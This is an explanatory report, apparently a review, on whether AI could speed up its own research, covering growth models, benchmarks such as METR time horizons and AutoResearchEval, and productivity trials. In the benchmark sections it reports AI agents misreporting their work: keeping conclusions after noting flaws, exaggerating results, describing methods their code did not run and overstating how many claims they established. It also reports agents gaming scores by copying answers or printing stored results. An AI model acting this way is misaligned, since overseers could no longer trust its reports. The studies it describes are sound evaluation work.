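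To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6% more compute per employee, so they estimated σ at 2.58.

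But a training method that works on a tiny model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need tests close to the size of the company's best models. Whitfill and Wu's second specification therefore estimates how many experiments of nearly that size a company could run, by dividing its research compute by the compute it uses to train its models. With the same 27 observations, σ is estimated at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

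The answers conflict because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If chips become ten times cheaper but training runs grow a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. During those years the companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute. If compute is measured in chips, they bought more of something that was getting cheaper, as companies do when it can readily replace labour. If it is measured in large experiments, they spent more on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

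Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the second specification relies on a number of large experiments that stays constant for a decade. The first specification avoids that problem, but if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it did.

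### What cannot happen at the same time

More chips would not remove every delay, because only so much research can be done in parallel. Standard growth models account for some duplication of work with a parameter, λ. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast, and 10,000 times as many make it 100 times as fast. The models set no upper limit on this speed-up, but Trammell argues that there must be one at any given time. For example, no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make a change, test it and learn from the result before making the next one.

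AI research has the same kind of sequence. If each experiment takes three days and depends on the result of the one before, five experiments take fifteen days whether a company has a thousand chips or a million. Faster chips would shorten each experiment, but more of the same chips would only let the company run other sequences at the same time. The researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they find.

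Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever lets many researchers work usefully at once, such as software for coordinating teams of agents. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology. If the technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology under study, an explosion still comes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

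AI systems have some advantages over human researchers in working together. New copies start with everything the original knows, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to permit a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but there could still be a limit. Copies of one model also tend to share its mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

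Nobody has measured how many agents can usefully work on the same problem at once. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Longer projects also run into harder problems, whose effects would be difficult to tell apart from those of crowding. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

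### More copies or more tasks

Standard growth models also treat enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. In these growth models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on the tasks AI can do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. If chips and human staff stay fixed, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Improving efficiency alone produces ever more AI labour for the same tasks, and the people doing the rest cannot keep up, while improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks. AI never does quite all of the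 research in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks quickly.

Tadepalli expresses each kind of progress as a return to research effort that must exceed 1. The return is 1.07 for efficiency, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The return is 3.45 for capability, based on AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only humans can still do.

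At that pace AI would take over more than 90% of the remaining work in a year, compared with the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for private business. Much of the disagreement about weak links is over which number is the better guide. Tadepalli's estimate is more recent and specific to AI research, but it assumes that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it, and that real research has the same mix of long and short tasks as a set of 96 test problems.

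When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published estimates, 49% of the simulations produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because few estimates exist and the figure depends on the ranges chosen to span them. The finding that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves also affected the results more than all the other inputs combined. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for their experiments would be a further obstacle.

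### Experiments that take physical time

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest including physical labour and capital in the idea production function, with a weight of 0.3, alongside cognitive work, with a weight of 0.7. If cognitive effort rose 25-fold a year and the physical inputs stayed the same, total research effort would rise about 9.5-fold a year (25^0.7). The 500-fold increase needed for a century of progress in a decade would then take just under three years instead of just under two.

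That delay is mild, but the calculation sets σ between thought and equipment at 1. If σ were 0.5, with the same weights and equipment, no amount of extra thinking could raise research effort more than 3.3-fold. Benjamin Jones expects the speed-up to differ by field. Pure mathematics and software design are almost entirely cognitive work, so AI could speed them up enormously, while drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments.

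Suppose a drug takes four years of laboratory work and eight years of clinical trials. If AI did the laboratory work instantly, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of twelve, only 1.5 times as fast. But the number of new drugs each year could rise much more, because companies can test different drugs at the same time if they have the money and the volunteers. If better design raised the success rate from one candidate in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Trials delay progress most when the result of one has to shape the next candidate, since three eight-year trials in a row would take 24 years.

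Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments researchers need. Whitfill and Wu point out that AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful tests. That would weaken the compute objection only if AI kept getting better at such predictions, because a one-time improvement doesn't change the condition for an explosion.

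Simulation could remove some of the waiting. Trammell notes that an accurate enough simulator of a robot factory's production line would let engineers test many changes at once instead of one after another. Simulators are easiest to build for systems people already understand, such as machines they designed. A new drug is much harder to simulate because its effects on the body are still unknown, and the trial is meant to discover them.

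## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

Every model of how much AI could speed up research depends on how much of the work AI can do. Researchers try to measure this by giving AI systems research tasks under fixed conditions and grading the results. Some tasks have an answer that a program can check in seconds, while others end in a complete paper that takes an expert days to judge. AI systems have improved very quickly on tasks with checkable answers but still do much worse on tasks that require judging what is worth doing.

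### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Tadepalli used it to estimate how fast AI takes over research work.

METR first has skilled people do each task, mostly in software and machine learning. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, they earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, answered wrongly or ran past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. AI models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line relating each model's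 chance of success to the length of the task. Such a curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, H is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is one hour and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes, and it fails half the time, so the horizon isn't how long the model can be left alone.

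In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months. More recently it has doubled about every four months, and Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same if the required success rate is 80%. The newest measurement is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

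| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes (about 90 by Anthropic's account) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

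The later figures are much less certain than the early ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 the best models passed nearly everything in the set, so the task length at which they would succeed half the time was near or beyond that of the longest tasks. METR (2026) had just enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR had also guessed the human times for many of the long tasks, because measuring them means paying an expert for days of work. The November update added much longer tasks.

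Errors in the human completion times affect the time horizons themselves more than their growth trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

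Doubling the length of tasks that AI can complete is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 26 AI models, and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens calculations like Tadepalli's, in which every doubling of task length lets AI take over the same share of the remaining work.

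### Experiments with a fixed goal

Researchers spend much of their time getting other people's code to run. In CORE-Bench, a test from 2024, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun the analysis and confirm the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. The test compares the system's results with those in the published paper, so a perfect score means that the system can repeat research for which people had already chosen the question, collected the data and written the code.

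Anthropic's speed-up test leaves more of the method up to the model. The company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

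Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all start from the same code. The human figure of 4 times is for a day of work, and a person given several weeks might do much better. Even so, a model that beats a skilled person's day of work by this much is clearly very good at this part of research.

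In another test, from April 2026, agents had to design their own experiments on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. The gap runs from the weak supervisor's result alone to the strong model's result after training on correct answers. If those results are 60% and 80%, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

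Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. Anthropic's agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. If each person worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as many hours, which accounts for some of their lead. But the agents' hours cost only about $22 each, and a company could buy many more.

Anthropic says that the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models and that people had chosen the problem and the scoring. These two limits may be connected, because agents that receive a score after every attempt can try hundreds of variations and keep whatever raises the score, including changes that work only in the test setting.

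### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose what to do next. The company picked 129 moments from real working sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher took a detour before getting back on course. It showed Claude models the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

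Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had gone wrong, which made the researcher easier to beat. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the same model won 64% of the time in the first kind of moment and 20% in the second, its suggestions would be better more than half the time overall only if researchers were going wrong in at least about two-thirds of moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that Claude already has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff.

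METR's November update included tasks of this sort. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same update included the week-long time horizon, so models that can finish a week of well-defined software work still can't reliably design a test that METR would want to run.

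### From a question to a finished paper

Yamada and colleagues built the AI Scientist to carry out a whole research project. A person names an area of machine learning, and the system proposes ideas, searches the literature and drops ideas that resemble existing work. It then writes code, runs many versions of an experiment, develops the most promising ones and drafts a paper.

In 2025, the team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received an average score of 6.33, above the usual threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell below it. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand.

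The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit them. The experiment shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often it would do so without people selecting its outputs. The system's common faults included naive ideas, code that did not implement the idea, and inaccurate citations.

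Peer review is also an inconsistent way to grade research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was how to control the character a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect when the data going into a model no longer resemble the data it was built for.

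Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using AI models, and more money for experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and produced finished documents, although 9 of 11 experts surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their first ideas also resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents gave up on them too soon, often after a small test on artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, concluded that no detector of the required kind could exist, and never tried another approach, though about 110 hours remained.

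Both agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced a paper with similar faults. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly before it had a method worth testing at scale.

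Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

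Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tested a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and reported every run instead of choosing the best. The agent had to find its own question about a social problem that it could study with public data. Each of the five runs produced a complete paper on a laptop without human advice. The papers covered subjects such as forest loss, heat forecasts and wetland mapping.

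Two AI reviewers from other companies read the final papers. One rated all five at workshop level. The other was stricter, giving that rating without reservation in three of its ten reviews and recommending rejection in two. Both gave high marks for correctness and low marks for novelty. No human expert graded the papers, so the scores cannot be compared with those from Kirgis and colleagues. The agents could avoid questions they were unlikely to answer, which helps explain why all five runs finished. Four of the five runs used the same new type of satellite data, although no run had access to the others.

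A separate AI system reran each study from its files and listed 40 problems, and the agents acted on all of them at least in part. In one draft, random data had worked as well as the satellite data, but the summary still presented the satellite data as useful. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established any benefit from the satellite data, which made the paper more accurate but not more important.

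### Projects rebuilt from published papers

Researchers test AI systems on more projects by hiding the findings of published papers and asking the systems to redo the work. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses 40 papers from ten fields. Systems get the research question, the raw data and related literature. A score of 50 means the result matches the original paper, and a higher score means it goes beyond it.

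The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5, with 32 in physics and 9 in chemistry. Most failures came from choosing the wrong experiment, or from evidence or findings that did not match the original paper's, and few came from crashes. The reports often looked professional, but their appearance was only weakly related to how much of the science they recovered. The newest Claude model in the comparison was Opus 4.7, so the scores are weak evidence about the best systems at the end of 2026.

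In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) assessed AI systems' research process as well as their reports. Their test, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks in seven fields. They ran eight AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, on every task and kept all the code, data and logs from the 800 runs. An AI judge searched these files for 45 types of failure. On a sample of 50 runs, it agreed with human experts about 92% of the time on whether a given failure was present.

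The most common failure, seen in 82.5% of runs, was that an agent found a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down, and still reported its original conclusion. In 78% of runs, the agent exaggerated its findings or hid negative ones in its report, and in 72% it described a method that its code did not carry out. Engineering problems made up only 8% of all failures.

Better models made some failures rarer. Invented results appeared in 3 of 100 runs for Opus 4.8, 3 of 100 for Sonnet 5, and 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max, but unsupported claims were about equally common in every system. Fei and colleagues argue that a simple rule requiring the agent to compare its report with its files before finishing could catch some unsupported claims. They did not test such a rule, but Fujimura's reviewer worked in much the same way, with encouraging results. AI systems did all 800 runs, so the study can't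 show how often human researchers make the same mistakes.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models in these comparisons. The main task is to rebuild a study that predicts movement from brain recordings, including when the recorded neurons change from one session to the next. Each system has 72 hours and one graphics chip, and must establish ten claims, including that its method beats every existing one on all three test subjects. Two AI judges score each stage against the original paper. The table shows average scores out of 100 for three OpenAI models using the same agent software.

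| Model | Design and planning | Running the experiments | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 41 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75 | 56 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78 | 66 | 71 |

All nine systems that Jiang and colleagues tested did worse at running experiments than at planning them. The study counts the quality of the evidence as part of running an experiment, so this result need not contradict that of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents handled the engineering well. The nine systems scored an average of 57 for writing the necessary code and 27 for the quality of their results. In both studies, agents could make experiments run but often failed to get convincing answers from them.

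The systems also overstated their own success. GPT-6 Astra reported in its first run that it had established eight of the ten claims, but one of the judges confirmed only four. GPT-5.6 Sol established three claims in the first sixteen minutes of its experiments and no more after that, but the number it reported rose to eight. Adding software designed for research did not reliably improve scores. GPT-5.5 scored 45 with ordinary agent software and between 21 and 43 with four research-specific systems.

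The verdicts depend on which model is the judge, since over the first run of all nine systems, Claude Opus 5 accepted 14 of 90 claims and GPT-6 Astra accepted 5. Jiang and colleagues used only two papers, so their test can't show how AI would do across science. But the rise from 45 to 71 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a good reason not to assume that newer models will fail as often as older ones did.

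### What the scores leave out

Tests with an automatic score are easy to repeat, and they resemble the tasks companies use to train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Companies have therefore improved AI most at the kind of task that is easiest to test. A high score on such tasks is weak evidence that AI can do work such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to recognise.

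An agent can also earn a high score without doing the research. In one AutoResearchEval task, an agent was supposed to learn the solution to an equation from data. It found the exact solution in the task's instructions and submitted that without opening the data. In another, the agent's program contained a real search for the best design, but the search was off by default and the program printed a stored answer. Fei and colleagues spotted both cases by reading the code.

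A model may also have seen the answer in training. Jiang and colleagues limited which papers their agents could look up, but could not rule out that a model had already learned from the original paper. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using unpublished questions. Such questions are hard to find in large numbers, and each needs an expert who has already spent months on the subject.

Other features of these tests make AI look worse than it is. A scoring guide based on one published paper may penalise a different method that is equally valid. Badly built software around a model can also keep it from doing as well as it could. On the other hand, the tests mostly leave out work with chemicals, living cells or laboratory instruments.

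The largest disagreement is over how much agents' weakness in open-ended research matters. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on such research and how much consists of improving well-defined measures. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, tests with a fixed goal cover most of the work that advances AI, and agents could speed it up a great deal while people still choose the questions. But if progress depends more on noticing that a whole approach is wrong, the test in which agents kept polishing a failed idea with 110 hours left is better evidence of how much they could contribute.

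## Trials of people working with and without AI

Tests of AI systems on their own leave out the person who would normally work with them. A researcher may catch an agent's mistake in a minute or waste a morning because of it. Uplift, meaning how much more people get done with AI than without it, must therefore be measured separately.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead. The users may have been faster to begin with, and they tend to save AI for the jobs that suit it. A randomised controlled trial avoids this by randomly assigning who gets AI, or which tasks they may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a large difference in results probably comes from AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways such trials can still go wrong. People who are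 supposed to work without AI may use it anyway, the AI company may update its model during the trial, and the tasks may be too short or artificial to resemble real work.

Early trials with programmers found large gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes one in which people using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a small programming task 55.8% faster than those without it. A later trial of 4,867 developers at three large companies found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior staff.

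### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR tested whether such gains extended to experts doing their normal work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

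Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were listed first, nobody could seem more productive by splitting one task into three. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

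Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Thirty-four economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who knew the trial's design, had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their error was mainly about AI rather than about judging time in general. Screen recordings showed them spending less of their time writing code and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could have made it feel faster.

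The result also depended on the measure. When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work would take. They also wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked, so counting lines would have shown a gain even though the work took longer.

Becker and colleagues chose a hard setting for AI, in which experts worked on large projects they knew well, and they warn against extending the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The models they tested are also out of date, since time horizons grew roughly tenfold over the following year. The trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, but it doesn't measure how much today's models help.

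### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

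METR doesn't trust these estimates, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. More developers than before refused to take part, since they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

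One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one such job and nine others that take 2 hours either way. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the other nine, the trial will show no saving. The bias in METR's data is probably much smaller, but it also understates the time AI saves. It may have slightly affected the 2025 trial too, because a participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* of holding back important or daunting tasks.

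Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took, because developers often started an agent on one task and did something else while it worked. METR thinks AI likely sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

None of METR's possible remedies is ideal. It could set everyone the same tasks, but those would be less like real work. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more of them might refuse. Higher pay for short, intensive trials might persuade people to work without AI, but the pay would have to keep rising as working that way becomes more tedious.

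### Newer trials, and what people report

The 2026 trial closest to research work tested whether AI helps people reproduce published results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Five people with master's degrees in data science each tried to reproduce ten of these results, five with an agent running GPT-5.4 and five without AI. The researchers randomly assigned which papers each person worked on and which of those they did with AI.

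Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with AI. The true difference was probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did all the work after a person had started it. The researchers could in principle have spent much of that time on something else, a benefit that session length doesn't measure.

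The trial had only five participants, all of them among the paper's authors. It measured speed but not correctness, because nobody had independently established what result each paper's code should give.

Other recent experiments found smaller time savings. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators copied details from the plans of medical trials into spreadsheets. When AI had filled in the spreadsheet for them to check, they took 121 minutes per plan on average, about 28% less time than by hand. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a 20% time saving, with no significant difference in the average share of tasks people completed.

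These percentages can't simply be averaged. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

Surveys cost less than trials and can cover newer models. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including researchers and academics, how much AI helped them. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because AI makes less important tasks worth doing. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have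 taken days by hand, without getting much closer to a result.

METR's staff, who knew about the mistaken beliefs in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared beliefs with measurements for the same people and tasks, so nobody can say how far to discount newer self-reports, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff report.

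In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR used an AI model to analyze records of seven staff members' work with agents and estimate how long it would have taken without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a rough upper limit on the real gain. The method covers only the work people chose to give to agents, so it can overstate the gain across all their work. For example, someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall.

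### Research ideas before and after the work

Experiments on research ideas need to measure quality, which matters more than how quickly the ideas are produced. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 specialists in language processing to propose new ways of prompting language models. A system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of the same topics, discarded the roughly 95% that were near-duplicates and ranked the rest.

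The team put every proposal into the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing where they came from. The reviewers rated the AI system's ideas as more novel on average. But they agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from AI. The researchers chose their topics and were randomly assigned a human or AI idea within them. They spent an average of 103 hours each running experiments and writing a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from a person or AI. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after they were carried out.

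| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments were run, but lower on every measure afterwards. With only 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the much larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is unlikely to be. Some researchers had to change details of the experiments, for example by replacing human evaluation with an automatic score, but Si and colleagues found that such changes explained little of the drop.

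Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the final ranking is weak evidence about whether current models have better ideas than people. The finding about reviewers is less likely to be out of date. Their scores for a proposal mostly did a poor job of predicting its scores after somebody had carried it out, which is a reason for caution about any study that evaluates only proposals.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 AI models the central puzzles from scientists' recent papers and asked the scientists to rate the resulting hypotheses. They collected usable ratings from 5,259 people, mostly in biology and medicine. The models rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists' own paper had proposed this, no model did.

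Bao and colleagues also tested AI models as judges. The models' ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists', and the models scored AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. A system that uses AI both to propose and to select ideas could therefore overrate its own suggestions unless people or experiments correct it.

### From one person to a whole laboratory

Progress depends on organisations, where one person's output becomes another's workload. If AI doubles the amount of code people write, their colleagues have twice as much to check. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review times, bugs per developer and failures per code change had grown several times faster than their output. Faros did not assign AI at random, so other changes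 at the companies may have contributed to these results.

A trial could measure AI's effect on organisations by giving it to some laboratories and not others. The trial would need many laboratories and enough time for them to finish projects, and by then newer models would have replaced the ones it tested.

A November 2024 paper, which no journal had published, seemed to provide much of this missing evidence. Its author, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large company giving an AI tool to about a thousand materials scientists. According to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, the paper claimed that the tool raised the discovery of new materials by 44% and the productivity of the top tenth of scientists by 81%. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* cited the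 study, and that the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service referred to it.

MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It did not release the details of its review, citing student privacy. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledged in a footnote, said they were speaking publicly because the paper was still influencing projections of AI's effect on science. Projections that relied on the 44% figure now need other evidence, though AI may well help materials scientists.

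## What AI companies report about their own research

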